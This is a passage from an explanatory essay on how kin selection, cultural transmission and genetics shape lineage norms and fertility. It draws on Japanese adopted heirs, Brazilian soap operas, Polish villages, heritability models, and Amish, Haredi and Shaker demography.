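The first term is the benefit to the recipients, weighted by relatedness, and the second is her own loss. The loss rises faster than the benefit, so it is small when she helps a little and large when she helps a lot. She does best when x = ρ, which means she values others exactly according to their relatedness to her.

A woman who doesn't know about the norm can't tell which women are her relatives, so the best she can do is give everyone a little help. A woman who follows the norm helps only her co-descendants and gives each the amount R that the norm prescribes. If R is 1, she values them as much as herself. The table shows the results for n = 20 and d = 0.1.

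| What the woman does | Women she helps | Help to each | Change in inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know who her relatives are | 19 | 0.025 | +0.006 |
| Recognises co-descendants and helps them according to relatedness | 3.3 | 0.143 | +0.034 |
| Follows a norm with R = 1/4 | 3.3 | 0.25 | +0.015 |
| Follows a norm with R = 1/2 | 3.3 | 0.5 | −0.18 |
| Follows a norm with R = 1 | 3.3 | 1 | −1.19 |

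A norm of treating co-descendants like nieces (R = 1/4) is better for her than ignorance. She gives each of them too much help, but she no longer wastes help on unrelated women. If the norm is to treat them like sisters (R = 1/2), she loses more by helping co-descendants too much than she gains by not helping unrelated women.

To find where the norm stops being worthwhile, we set the two results equal:

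γ(n − 1)(rR − ½R²) = (n − 1) × ½(γr)²

Dividing by n − 1 and rearranging gives R² − 2rR + γr² = 0, so

R = r(1 ± √(1 − γ))

With r = 0.143 and γ = 0.176, the limits are about 0.013 and 0.272. Between these limits, a woman does better by following the norm than by not knowing who her relatives are. Below 0.013, she helps her relatives so little that she would do better to help everyone alike.

An ancestor would gain most from R = 1, because she is equally related to a helper and a recipient of the same generation. If everyone obeyed, the average help between two women in a group would be 0.176, about seven times the 0.025 that their own genetic interests favour. But a woman loses if she accepts an R above 0.272. At that value the average is 0.048, so the ancestor can at most nearly double the help among her descendants.

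More migration raises the limit. If half of all daughters leave, a woman has on average only 0.3 co-descendants in her group, but about three-quarters of them are sisters. The norm can then prescribe an R of up to about 0.81 before she would do better without it. Stucky and Gardner therefore expect traditions to require the most generosity per relative where groups are large and many people leave, because recognising kin is most useful there.

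### Why selection might not keep such a norm

The best strategy in the table is to learn from the tradition who one's relatives are but ignore its instruction to be extra generous. For a woman in the example, this strategy is more than twice as good as following a norm with R = 1/4. Selection can favour the extra generosity only if people can't learn who their relatives are without it.

In some societies, learning the genealogy may be hard to separate from contributing. If elders recite it only at a feast to which every household contributes, a man who never contributes may not learn who his third cousins are. But he has to hear it only once, so something else must keep him generous afterward, such as the disapproval of his relatives or fear of the dead. Stucky and Gardner's model includes neither. They also raise the related problem that selection might make people less susceptible to supernatural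 claims that lead them to act against their own interests.

The model also assumes that groups split when they grow too large, so helping a relative never leaves less room for one's own children. In a crowded farming village, a cousin's sons might compete with one's own for the same fields, which would make helping the cousin less worthwhile. The model also follows women, whereas the Chinese patrilineage consists of men who stay and wives who move in. Reversing the sexes might not be enough to adapt it, because men can differ much more than women in how many children they have, which changes how closely group members are related.

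The model predicts that a norm of extra generosity has the least room to spread in groups with little migration. Many villages in southern China seem to conflict with this prediction, because men of one lineage lived together there for generations and yet had elaborate ancestral rites. Perhaps the rites did not involve giving much to each distant cousin, or perhaps they served mainly to hold land together. To test the prediction, researchers would need to compare how much people gave to third cousins in these villages and in more mobile societies.

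Stucky and Gardner show that kin selection could favour a tradition of this kind. They did not test their model on the history of a real society, so their result isn't evidence that any actual tradition spread this way. The model also covers only the favouring of kin, which includes a Chinese son's duty to help his relatives but not his duty to produce a son himself.

The descendant-leaving hypothesis, when used to explain why people care about lineage, is a version of the cultural selection account in which genetic descendants are what counts. It would therefore count against the hypothesis if people readily worshipped, or passed their property to, those who share none of their genes. *Kin selection favors religious traditions* describes a small example among the Bentian of south-east Borneo, who revere some ancestors they do not descend from because those ancestors were important to the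 community. Japan offers a much larger example.

### Adopted heirs in Japan

The traditional Japanese household, or *ie*, was meant to outlast its members. Its head held its property and name in trust and passed them to a single successor. *Adoptive expectations* (Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues, 2013) explains that under Edo-period law (1603–1868), the whole household had to go to one designated male with the family name. A household without such an heir could lose everything to the state or to distant cousins. A head who had no son, or who thought his son incapable, could adopt a grown man as his heir.

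Adopted men took the family's name and swore allegiance to its ancestors. Many also married a daughter of the family, and if the best candidate already had a wife, the family could adopt the couple. Japan's Taihō Code of 702, which followed Chinese models, had limited adoption to blood kin, but the restriction did not last. The Confucian scholar Dazai Shundai (1680–1747) condemned his country's adoptions as "barbarous" and "promiscuous", but his criticism apparently had little effect.

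In 2000, Japanese offices registered 80,790 adoptions, 98 per cent of them of adults. Affection was often not the motive. Mehrotra and colleagues quote research in which people thought it ethically acceptable to adopt for worldly reasons, without expecting to love the new son. In some families that adopted a professional successor, there was no intimacy between parent and heir. Concern for lineage therefore need not come from tenderness towards children.

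Some families adopted an heir even when they had a son. Field studies of rural Japan found that between a quarter and a third of families had at some time replaced a biological son with an adopted one. Four Roman emperors in a row, from Nerva to Antoninus Pius, also adopted their successors, but none of them had a living son to pass over. The next emperor, Marcus Aurelius, had a son and left him the empire.

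A family that has adopted an outsider can still claim unbroken descent. According to the anthropologist Matthews Hamabata, whom Mehrotra and colleagues cite, the head of such a family, when asked about his lineage, would point to the tablets on the household altar and say they named his ancestors. He would conveniently forget that some of these men had come from other families.

### What the family firms show

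Mehrotra and colleagues tracked succession until 2000 in nearly all the non-financial companies that listed on Japanese stock exchanges between 1949 and 1970. They had usable data on 425 cases in which the person controlling a firm for its family departed. A blood heir took over in 242 cases, and an adopted son or a son-in-law did in 42. In 81, the family hired a professional manager but kept a large stake, and in the other 60 it sold out. In 22 of the 42 cases with a non-blood heir, the family had a biological son it could have chosen.

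In 1958, for example, the family behind the car-maker Suzuki adopted a 28-year-old banker, Osamu Matsuda, who married the eldest daughter of the family's head. As Osamu Suzuki, he became president in 1978, the fourth adopted heir in a row to run the firm. He later chose his son-in-law, Hirotaka Ono, as his successor over his son, saying that Ono was more capable.

All but two of the adopted heirs in the study had married a daughter of the family, so their adoption does not show that these families cared about the firm's name and not about their genes. A daughter's children are as closely related to her father as a son's children are. A father who gives the firm to an able son-in-law may be doing as much for his genetic grandchildren as one who gives it to his son, and more if the son would have ruined it. The adopted heir's genes replace the family's only if he has children with someone else.

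Blind and Lottanti von Mandach (2015), in *Not a Coincidence*, question how much the study has to do with adoption. They checked seven heirs Mehrotra and colleagues had named as examples. Four, including Ono, were sons-in-law who were never adopted, and the other three had joined their families before 1962, when the study's data begin. They argue that the findings mostly concern arranged marriage. They also note that many scholars now doubt the *ie* was as old or as widespread as people once thought, and that a 1947 revision of the civil code abolished some of its main functions.

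Inheritance tax also helps explain the large number of adult adoptions. Japan taxes each heir's share of an estate separately, at rates that rise with its size, so a family can lower its bill by adding an heir. Blind and Lottanti von Mandach consider this the main motive since the war. The annual totals are therefore a poor measure of how many people want someone to carry on their house. The older rural studies provide better evidence. So do families that adopted a married couple, because they had no daughter carrying on the genes, but nobody seems to have counted how many families did this.

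### Which account predicts an unrelated heir

The direct genetic account predicts that a man without children will prefer a nephew to a stranger as his heir. The Chinese rule fits this well, and the account can also explain the Japanese practice of adopting a son-in-law. Adopting an unrelated couple is harder to explain, unless the old head adopts them for help in his last years, which would make sense if he has no child to look after him.

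If neighbours respect the head of a Japanese house for passing it on, social reinforcement explains why he might want an heir, even one unrelated to him. It does not explain why Japanese neighbours accepted an unrelated heir while Chinese neighbours wanted a nephew. Cultural selection might explain that difference.

A simple calculation shows how the Japanese norm could have spread. Suppose each head of a house raises two children, each equally likely to be a boy or a girl. A quarter of heads then have no son. If houses accept only blood sons as heirs, about 6 per cent of them will last through ten successions (0.75¹⁰). If nine in ten heads without a son adopt one, about 78 per cent will. If half of all houses started with each rule, 93 per cent of the survivors would be houses that adopt. This result doesn't depend on how the heads feel about blood. The houses that died out may still have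 had plenty of descendants through daughters, so a norm can help a house last without helping its founder's genes spread.

The Chinese rule could have survived for a similar reason. A lineage of fifty households can lose a few without dying out, and it usually has a nephew available to adopt, whereas a Japanese house had to find its own successor in each generation. On this reading, each country's rule for choosing an heir suited the unit that had to last, which was the lineage in China and the single house in Japan.

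There is little direct evidence that houses that adopted heirs outlasted others. Mehrotra and colleagues cite researchers who link the long lives of many Japanese family firms to adopted heirs. They also found that return on assets improved by 2.2 percentage points more after a non-blood heir took over than after a blood heir did. But their study included only companies that had already done well enough to be listed, so it leaves out houses that chose a poor heir and went bankrupt. Blind and Lottanti von Mandach suggest that successful firms may also attract better sons-in-law. They cite a study that found that in the 1990s, firms run by sons-in-law did worse than firms run by sons.

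The combined account fits unrelated heirs best. A household head who has learned to value the house itself can be satisfied by anyone who will carry it on, and the norm that lets him choose a stranger may have survived because houses that insisted on blood heirs ran out of sons. The Japanese distinction between grandchildren of the house and "outside grandchildren", the children of a daughter who has married into another family, could help test this account. Both kinds are equally related to their grandfather. If he worries about the future of the house's grandchildren but gives little thought to that of the outside grandchildren, even when he sees them equally often, the rules of the house are shaping his concern.

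Those rules did not stop parents from being attached to the children they already had. Hamabata describes a matriarch who could barely stand the pain of knowing that her son would not succeed his father, but who accepted that the family had to choose the head of the household by merit.

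## Falling birth rates: what happens when the norms change

The rules of the Chinese lineage and the Japanese house lasted for centuries, but family size has changed within two or three generations. In Brazil, the fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. Europe's decline was slower. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finland, reports that mothers in most European countries typically had more than five children in the late nineteenth century and fewer than three by about 1970. The United Nations put the world average for 2024 at about 2.25, compared with roughly five in the 1960s. South Korea's official figure for 2024 was 0.75.

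A fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived her whole life under one year's birth rates. In much of the world, the fertility rate is now too low to maintain the population. Geruso and Spears (2023) report that demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today.

Genetic change can't explain this decline. Forty years is less than two generations, and selection would have worked in the opposite direction, because people from large families make up more of the next generation. People's circumstances, or what they had learned to want, must have changed. But the number of children people had doesn't always match the number they wanted. A woman who had eight children in 1900 may have wanted four.

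### Soap operas in Brazil

Brazil's government had no policy to limit births, and for a time even advertising contraceptives was illegal. Meanwhile, the share of households with a television rose from 8 per cent in 1970 to 81 per cent in 1991. The most popular programmes were the Globo network's evening soap operas, or novelas. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) investigated whether these programmes led women to have fewer children.

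In an earlier version of the study, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) found that in 115 novelas, 72 per cent of the leading women aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one. The plots followed four or five families at once, and large families would have meant too many characters. The programmes did not openly promote family planning. But in a focus group the researchers cite, women used pictures to portray television families as small, rich and happy, and ordinary families as larger, poor and unhappy. Viewers who kept seeing small families together with wealth and happiness could have come to want small families through the kinds of learning that Rigoli and Lennon describe.

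Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas by 1970, 1,300 by 1980 and 3,147 by 1991. The researchers could therefore compare births in the same area before and after the signal arrived, while allowing for the nationwide decline. They used children's ages in the 1991 census to work out which women had given birth in each year from 1979.

Globo's television signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or about 5 per cent of the average, according to Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012). An extra 1.6 years of schooling was associated with a reduction of the same size. Globo accounted for only about 7 per cent of the overall fall in fertility.

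La Ferrara and colleagues found that births in an area fell once Globo's signal arrived, but that a signal due to arrive later had no effect. Governments also awarded broadcasting licences largely as political favours. Both facts count against the possibility that Globo expanded first into areas where births were already falling.

It is less certain that the novelas themselves were responsible. Parents did pay attention to them. In a third of the areas Globo reached, the 20 most popular names for children born in 1994 included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5 per cent of other areas. Globo also had a larger effect on women within four years of a heroine's age. Comparing Globo with a rival network that relied on imported programmes is little help in judging whether novelas mattered more than television in general. The researchers take the rival's lack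 of a statistically significant effect as further evidence for the influence of novelas, but in areas without Globo its estimated effect was a fall of 0.4 percentage points, close to Globo's and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Globo had no clear effect on women under 25. Brazilian women had an average of one child by the age of 24 in both 1970 and 1991, and most of the decline in births came from women who stopped having children sooner. This seems to contradict the combined account, which predicts that young people's values will change first. However, the novelas may have mainly reduced the wish for a fourth or fifth child, and most women under 25 were still deciding about a first or second.

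The timing of the effect fits less well with slow learning. Births fell as soon as the signal arrived and then stayed at about the same lower level. Among women aged 30 to 49, a year of exposure in their thirties reduced births more than a year in their teens, though few of them could watch Globo as teenagers. Perhaps many of these women already wanted to stop having children, and the novelas made stopping seem respectable.

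Globo's arrival didn't make food or school uniforms more expensive, and its effect on birth rates was strongest in poor and less educated households. This makes it hard to attribute the effect to rising costs. But the novelas also showed expensive goods and new ways of life, so viewers may have felt that having another child would mean giving up more.

### Educated neighbours in rural Poland

Women with more education usually have fewer children. One reason may be that they can earn more, so they lose more income by staying at home with a baby. An educated woman may also influence how many children her neighbours have. To separate these effects, Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues interviewed 1,995 women in 21 Polish villages and one town (*Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, 2014).

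The communities were close together and shared a religion and ethnicity, and about two-thirds of the women lived in households that still farmed for their own needs. Women aged 45 or over had an average of 3.8 children, but the average ranged from 3.0 to 4.8 across communities. Poland's national fertility rate at the time was 1.38.

The researchers measured education in standard deviations, a unit based on how much it varied. A woman with one standard deviation more education than others in her community had 13 per cent fewer children. Regardless of her own education, an increase of one standard deviation in the community's average went with 18 per cent fewer children. After accounting for other differences, the researchers predicted 1.6 children per woman in the most educated community and 3.3 in the least educated. The margins of error for the two effects overlap, so it is uncertain whether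 neighbours' education matters more than a woman's own.

Less educated women had fewer children where more of their neighbours had been to university. The people closest to these women also tended to be better educated. Colleran and colleagues found no sign that highly educated women responded most strongly to living in an educated community. One might expect them to if such communities had small families mainly because they offered better jobs and schools, since highly educated women could benefit most from these. Family sizes were also more alike in the more educated communities, even where women's education varied widely.

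These results fit the idea that people copy their neighbours, but they come from a single round of interviews in 22 communities. A good local employer could produce the same pattern by attracting educated families and giving their less educated neighbours a reason to have fewer children. The researchers accounted for wealth, farming, paid work and population density, but they couldn't account for every possible influence. They also asked women about their current friends, although many of the older women had had their children decades earlier.

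Copying could also explain how small families spread between communities. In models reviewed in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, contact with better educated neighbours leads groups with little education to adopt small families earlier than they would on their own. This resembles the historical pattern, in which the decline in birth rates often began among educated people and then spread to poorer neighbours with the same language or religion.

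The new norm became common because people who hadn't grown up with it adopted it. Cultural selection that relies on parents passing norms to their children can't explain this spread, because families with the new norm had fewer children to pass it on to. Cultural selection can therefore favour a norm that reduces the number of descendants, if enough people copy it from outside their family.

### Fewer relatives, less encouragement

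A woman may also have fewer children if more of the people around her are unrelated to her. In *Why are modern families small?* (2005), the psychologist Lesley Newson and colleagues proposed that modern life reduces contact with relatives and therefore weakens the pressure to have children. This kin influence hypothesis starts from Hamilton's rule. When a woman has a baby, her mother gains a grandchild, while a colleague gains no relative and may see less of her. Selection could therefore have made relatives more inclined than friends to encourage births, even if they never think about genes.

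In a village where most conversations are with relatives, a young wife constantly hears encouragement to have children. If she moves to a city, she hears it less often and hears more about careers and holidays. She may then encourage her own daughter less than her mother encouraged her, so norms could keep changing for generations after people moved away from their relatives.

The hypothesis combines an inherited tendency to favour kin with learning from approval. People wouldn't need to inherit a wish for many children of their own, because their relatives' wishes would be enough.

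In Poland, Colleran and colleagues found no evidence that women in more educated communities had a smaller share of relatives among their close contacts. Education therefore doesn't seem to have reduced fertility by replacing relatives with friends. But a full test of the hypothesis would need to compare women who have many relatives around them with otherwise similar women who have few.

Such a comparison would have to account for childcare. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, a review of research on family size, notes that modernisation breaks up kin networks and leaves parents with fewer potential helpers. A woman who lives far from her mother loses both encouragement and a babysitter. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing women whose relatives all live too far away to help. If encouragement matters, women whose relatives phone every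 day should have more children than those who seldom hear from them.

### Contraception and the cost of children

If earlier generations had large families mainly because they couldn't prevent births, contraception could have reduced fertility without changing what people wanted. Sterilisation and the pill accounted for much of the decline in Brazil. But Poland's fertility began to fall around 1910, half a century before the pill. Better contraception makes it easier to stop after two children, but it doesn't explain why a couple would want to when their grandparents might have welcomed six.

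Falling child mortality is another reason to have fewer births. A couple who want three surviving children need five births if they expect two in every five children to die, but only three if they expect all of them to live. This probably matters over the long run, but it can't explain much of the difference between the Polish communities, where few young children died.

Children have also become more expensive for their parents. A ten-year-old on a farm can look after the goats and a younger sister, while one in a city needs years of schooling before earning anything. According to the review of research on family size, siblings compete more for their parents' money and attention where jobs depend on skills. Parents may then prefer two children with a good education to five without one.

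Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in birth rates economic change explains. O'Sullivan (2023) argues that historical evidence gives little support to the common assumption that rising incomes, urbanisation or education drive fertility decline. The Polish results seem to contradict her on education, but they concern differences within one small region rather than the history of whole countries.

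Economic and social explanations can both be right. The first couples to have small families may have been responding to the cost of schooling. Their neighbours may then have copied them because small families had become a sign of success. Colleran and colleagues point out that why the first people changed and why others followed are separate questions.

### Fewer descendants in better positions

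Some evolutionary researchers have proposed that small families maximise genetic success in the long run. On this view, parents with fewer children can give each a better start, and their richer descendants eventually have more children. This advantage would have to be large, because a couple with two children will have as many grandchildren as a couple with four only if their children have, on average, twice as many children each.

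*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this idea with Swedish records on 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929, following their descendants through up to four generations. People who had fewer children had descendants with higher social and economic positions, especially if the family had started out well off. But those descendants did not have more children, so the smaller families ended up with fewer descendants overall. Bolund (2017) adds that having a large family did not reduce the survival, mating success or fertility of a person's grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

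The study was observational, so parents with many children may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their descendants. Bolund also notes that studies of other populations have reached conflicting results. In Sweden, public services may have protected children in large families from disadvantages that would have mattered more elsewhere. Wealth might also help a family survive some future disaster, a possibility that a study of four generations cannot rule out.

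The Swedish findings count against the claim that small families serve their founders' genetic interests today, but they don't rule out an inherited wish to see one's children do well. For most of human history, parents who secured land or allies for their children probably had more grandchildren as a result. The same wish could now lead parents to have only two children and pay for them to go to university.

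The findings also help to distinguish the desire for many genetic descendants, which calls for a large family, from the desire for a respected family, which may be easier to achieve with a small one. If the Swedish parents were thinking about their lineage at all, their behaviour fits the second aim better.

### What people still want

People still want children. Morgan found in 2003 that intentions to have them were still widespread in low-fertility countries, and Brazilian women continued to have their first child at about the same age while the country's fertility fell by half. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a recent review, notes that parents in industrialised countries invest more in each child as fertility falls.

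The blogger dynomight points out in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* that people freeze their eggs, go through difficult fertility treatment and adopt at great expense. *Current global status of male reproductive health* describes the growth of assisted conception as exponential. Some of this growth comes from better technology and people starting families later, so it doesn't show that the wish for a child has become stronger. But couples who endure repeated treatment plainly want more than social approval.

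This pattern suggests that caring for a child who is present is different from wanting many children. Parents still respond to babies in much the same way, but the number of children they want has changed enormously. Inherited responses to babies' cries and smiles could explain why care has persisted, but they could not determine whether a couple thinks a proper family has two children or six. Couples could learn that number from the people around them.

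However, a single inherited motive could produce the same pattern. A mother may decide against a third child because she loves the two she has and wants to spend more time and money on them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to find people whose desired family size changed although the time and money needed to raise a child did not. The Brazilian and Polish studies come closest, and both suggest that other people's example matters. They provide moderate support for the distinction, because neither could rule out changes in what parents felt each child needed.

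The wish for at least one child is harder to classify. It has lasted better than the wish for six, but is far from universal. If South Korea's fertility rate stayed at 0.75 children per woman, at least a quarter of women would never have a child, even if no one had more than one. Some of them would want a child but lack a partner, a suitable home or the time, and others would not want one. An inherited attraction to babies, a norm that adults should become parents, and a desire for someone to love could all contribute to the wish for a first child. Once a couple have that child, most of these reasons become less pressing.

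### Genes and the number of children

Genetic change can't have caused the decline, but genetic differences help explain why some people have more children than others. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews studies of twins and families in countries where fertility has already fallen. Most of the studies estimate heritability at between 0.2 and 0.4. Heritability is the share of the variation in a population that reflects genetic differences, so a figure of 0.3 doesn't mean that genes are responsible for 30 per cent of any one person's wish for children.

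Among Danish twins, the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before the country's birth rate fell, but reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the decline. Kim (2019) suggests that weaker expectations about family life allowed differences in people's preferences to have more effect. Where everyone marries young and has as many children as they can, a woman who dislikes babies may have as many as her sister who adores them. Once women can choose how many children to have, the sister who adores babies has more.

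This gives some support to the direct genetic account. Research in the United States has found that genetic differences also help explain how many children people want and expect, with heritability estimates from 0.24 to 0.76. But the relevant genes might influence how carefully a person uses contraception, how easily they find a partner or how much they enjoy their work, rather than directly affecting the wish for children. The Danish findings also imply that norms affect how much genetic differences matter.

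### Will selection raise birth rates again?

If people with certain genes have more children, those genes will become more common. Collins and Page used this principle to forecast fertility after a country has completed its decline. They started with the breeder's equation, which farmers and biologists use to predict how selection will change a trait:

change per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here h² is the heritability of fertility, f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average size of the family that a child comes from. θ is larger than f because big families contain more of the children. Suppose half of women have one child and half have three. The average is two children per woman, but three-quarters of all children belong to families of three, so θ is 2.5. With a heritability of 0.3, average fertility rises by 0.3 × (2.5 − 2), or 0.15 children, in the next generation.

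The result depends on how much family sizes vary. The table shows four populations in which women have an average of two children.

| Family sizes | Average family a child comes from (θ) | Rise per generation if h² = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every woman has two | 2.0 | 0 |
| 80 per cent have two, 10 per cent one, 10 per cent three | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Half have one, half have three | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| Random variation, as Collins and Page assume | 3.0 | 0.30 |

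Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, as they would if births occurred independently and at random. The variance then equals the mean, so θ is exactly f + 1, and selection adds 0.3 children per generation whether women have an average of one child or three. A strong norm of having two children would make family sizes more similar and slow the increase. The Polish study found that family sizes were more similar in educated communities.

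The model projects world fertility of 2.21 by the end of the century, compared with 1.82 without selection. It projects a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100, still growing, compared with 11.3 billion without selection. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will evolution undo the demographic transition* considers such a rebound highly plausible but warns that the modelling paper makes strong assumptions.

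The most questionable assumption is that no new influence will lower fertility. Collins and Page acknowledge this and describe a model by Kolk and colleagues in which people inherit preferences from their parents but copy lifestyles from others. When a low-fertility lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly and births fall. People who resist it have more children, and fertility eventually recovers. But if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing, fertility may stay low. Genes that made someone ignore soap operas, for example, might not help them resist the next influence.

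Earlier forecasts have also done poorly. First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up* describes a paper in which Collins and Oliver Richards proposed that a then-recent rise in developed countries had begun a broad return to above-replacement fertility. Fertility has since fallen in most of those countries. This doesn't refute the principle, since selection could be raising fertility slowly while changing norms lower it faster.

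Selection could also raise fertility, but not enough to stop the population from shrinking. If women in the most fertile group have 1.8 children on average, the population will decline even when everyone belongs to that group. Robin Hanson raised doubts about the rebound in *How Long Will Population Fall?* on Overcoming Bias. One of the 2018 paper's two authors replied there that it was fair to ask whether fertility would return to replacement level, and called for more research on how culture and heritability interact.

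Contraception may have changed what selection favours. A wish for children now makes a large difference to how many a person has, so selection may be strengthening a wish that it once favoured only weakly. Children may also learn the wish for a large family from their parents, in which case its spread would depend on how many of those children keep it as adults.

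## Religious communities that reward large families, and those that forbid them

The Amish are a Christian group in North America who farm, drive horse-drawn buggies and live largely apart from their neighbours. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* reports that Amish families have five or more children on average and that at least 85 per cent of these children join the church as young adults. Few outsiders convert, yet the Amish population grew from about 318,000 in 2017 to 421,000 in 2026.

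Israel's Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, have grown about as fast. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) estimates their number at 1.31 million, up from about 20,600 in 1948, although immigration accounted for some of the early growth. Haredi women average 6.2 children, compared with 2.3 for other Jewish women in Israel. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) gives higher figures, 1.45 million people and 6.5 children per woman, probably because the two reports identify Haredim differently.

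### How the communities reward parents and keep their children

Haredi families and neighbours expect young people to marry early and have many children, in keeping with the biblical commandment to be fruitful and multiply. Among people aged 25 to 29, 9 per cent of Haredim are single, compared with 64 per cent of other Israeli Jews. Parents often help a couple buy a flat as a wedding gift, and community funds offer interest-free loans.

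Leaving a Haredi community is hard. Only 16 per cent of Haredi boys take any of Israel's school-leaving exams, compared with 86 per cent of pupils in state schools, so a man who leaves has few qualifications and may also lose his relatives' help. In The Times of Israel's *'Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle'*, one man who left said he hadn't known how the human body worked and had believed prayer alone could cure illness.

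The same article reports that 12.5 per cent of Israelis born between 1997 and 2001 and raised in Haredi homes no longer identify as Haredi, and Regev and Miletzky use 13.5 per cent. Ynet's *Switching sides* reports a Pew Research Center survey finding that more than 90 per cent stay, but Pew interviewed only 591 Jewish adults in all, so few of them can have grown up Haredi.

Amish children usually leave school at about 14, and as young adults they choose whether to accept baptism. If baptised members later leave, other members shun them, for example by refusing to eat at the same table. Someone who leaves before baptism usually avoids formal shunning but still loses the daily company of a congregation of 20 to 40 households. Parents of large families have their neighbours' respect, and those who farm also have more help with the work.

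In both communities, approval comes with practical benefits such as flats, loans and farm work, so we can't tell from the high birth rates what effect approval would have on its own.

### A rule for growth

A simple rule describes how fast such a community grows:

growth factor per generation = fertility × retention / 2

Fertility is the number of children per woman, and retention is the share of children who stay as adults. We divide by two because each child has two parents. The rule ignores converts and deaths before adulthood.

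If women in a community have six children each and 85 per cent of those children stay, each generation is 6 × 0.85 / 2 = 2.55 times the size of the last. In a community where women have 1.6 children each and all of the children stay, the multiple is 0.8. After three generations, 1,000 people in the first community would become about 16,600, and 1,000 in the second 512.

If generations are 27 years apart, a population that grows 2.55-fold each generation doubles every 20 years, which is the rate Elizabethtown College gives for the Amish. They have grown a little more slowly since 2017, at a rate that would double their population in about 22 years. If 85 per cent of children stay Amish, that rate corresponds to between five and six children per woman.

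The table also applies the rule to the Haredim. Its third row uses the forecast in the Taub Center's *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025) that Haredi fertility will fall to 4.3 by the end of the 2030s.

| Community | Children per woman | Share who stay | Growth factor | Share who must stay to maintain numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example based on the Amish | 6 | 85% | 2.55 | 33% |
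| Haredim today | 6.2 | 86.5% | 2.68 | 32% |
| Haredim, with forecast fertility | 4.3 | 86.5% | 1.86 | 47% |
| Example with low fertility | 1.6 | 100% | 0.8 | Not possible |

A community that averages six children per woman could maintain its numbers even if almost two-thirds of those children left. A community with below-replacement fertility shrinks even if nobody leaves, so it needs converts.

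This fits cultural selection through families, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, since researchers study the Amish and the Haredim partly because they have grown. A fair test would also include communities that had large families but lost most of their young people.

In the 1970s Israel's Arab citizens had more children per woman than the Haredim, but their fertility has since fallen to 2.6. Regev and Miletzky link the fall to women's education and employment. Yet Cahaner and Malach report that 81 per cent of Haredi women now have jobs, about the same share as among other Jewish women in Israel, and Haredi women still have almost three times as many children as those other women. Paid work alone evidently doesn't lead to small families, at least where relatives and neighbours still expect large ones.

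### A community without births

The Shakers, a Protestant sect whose founders came to America from England in 1774, required every member to be celibate. Men and women, including married couples who joined, lived as brothers and sisters in the same villages. Celibacy meant that the sect could not replace its members through births, however loyal they were. It relied on converts and on orphans it took in, but many of the orphans left when they grew up. The Shakers had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and two by the early 2020s.

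A celibate community can survive as long as enough outsiders join. If 5 per cent of members die or leave each year and 200 people convert, the community settles at 4,000 members, because 5 per cent of 4,000 is 200. If only 20 people convert each year, it shrinks towards 400. Catholic monasteries have survived for well over a thousand years by recruiting from families that had children.

The Shakers are also relevant to the social reinforcement explanation. Most adult converts had grown up among people who approved of parenthood, but they gave it up in a community that approved of celibacy. However, they chose to join, and people with little desire for children may have found that choice easier.

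### Genes, departures and money

Similar self-selection could help explain large families. If people who want few children leave, those who remain will want more on average, even if the community's norms have no effect. If the wish for children is partly genetic, repeated departures could also change which genes the community's next generation inherits.

If the 13.5 per cent of young Haredim who leave had stayed and had two children each, the Haredi average would be 5.6 instead of 6.2. Departures in one generation would then explain only about 0.6 of the 3.9-child difference between Haredim and other Israeli Jews. If the heritability of fertility is 0.3, within the range Collins and Page report, only about 0.17 of a child would carry over genetically to the next generation.

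The rise in Haredi fertility is even harder to explain by genes because, like the fall in birth rates elsewhere, it was too fast for genetic change. According to Regev and Miletzky, the average rose from 4.8 births per woman in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003. Among the Litvaks, the Haredi stream that most emphasises religious study, it doubled from 3.7 in 1955 to 7.4 in 2000. Immigrants and converts may have contributed to the increase, but Regev and Miletzky attribute it to the growing ideal of a "society of learners", in which men devote themselves to religious study and large families have high standing.

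A genetic contribution to large families is more plausible for the Amish, who have had few converts since they settled in America in the eighteenth century. But large families were common throughout rural America until the late nineteenth century, so any large difference in fertility between people who left the Amish and those who stayed can be only four or five generations old. Under the assumptions used for the Haredim, genetic selection over that period would add less than one child to the Amish average.

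Researchers could test the genetic explanation by studying the grandchildren of people who left the Amish. If genes keep Amish families large, these grandchildren should want more children than their neighbours do, even though they grew up outside the community. If norms are the cause, most of the difference should have disappeared.

Money also affects fertility. Regev and Miletzky suggest that cuts in child allowances contributed to the fall in Haredi fertility after 2003. Brainerd and Malkova (2025), in *How Religion Mediates the Fertility Response to Maternity Benefits*, studied how women's upbringing affected their response to such payments. In 1982, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, then Soviet republics, introduced a payment at birth, 18 months of job protection and monthly support until the child's first birthday. The researchers compared births there with births in similar East European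 countries that had not expanded their benefits.

IZA World of Labor's *How religion shapes fertility responses to pronatalist policies* reports that the reform made women aged 18 to 33 who had grown up in religious households 24 per cent more likely to have a child. Women from non-religious families did not respond. Perhaps the women raised in religious households already wanted another child and the money made it affordable. If so, a norm they learned at home influenced births decades later, but only once they could afford another child.

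### When a religious leader changes what earns approval

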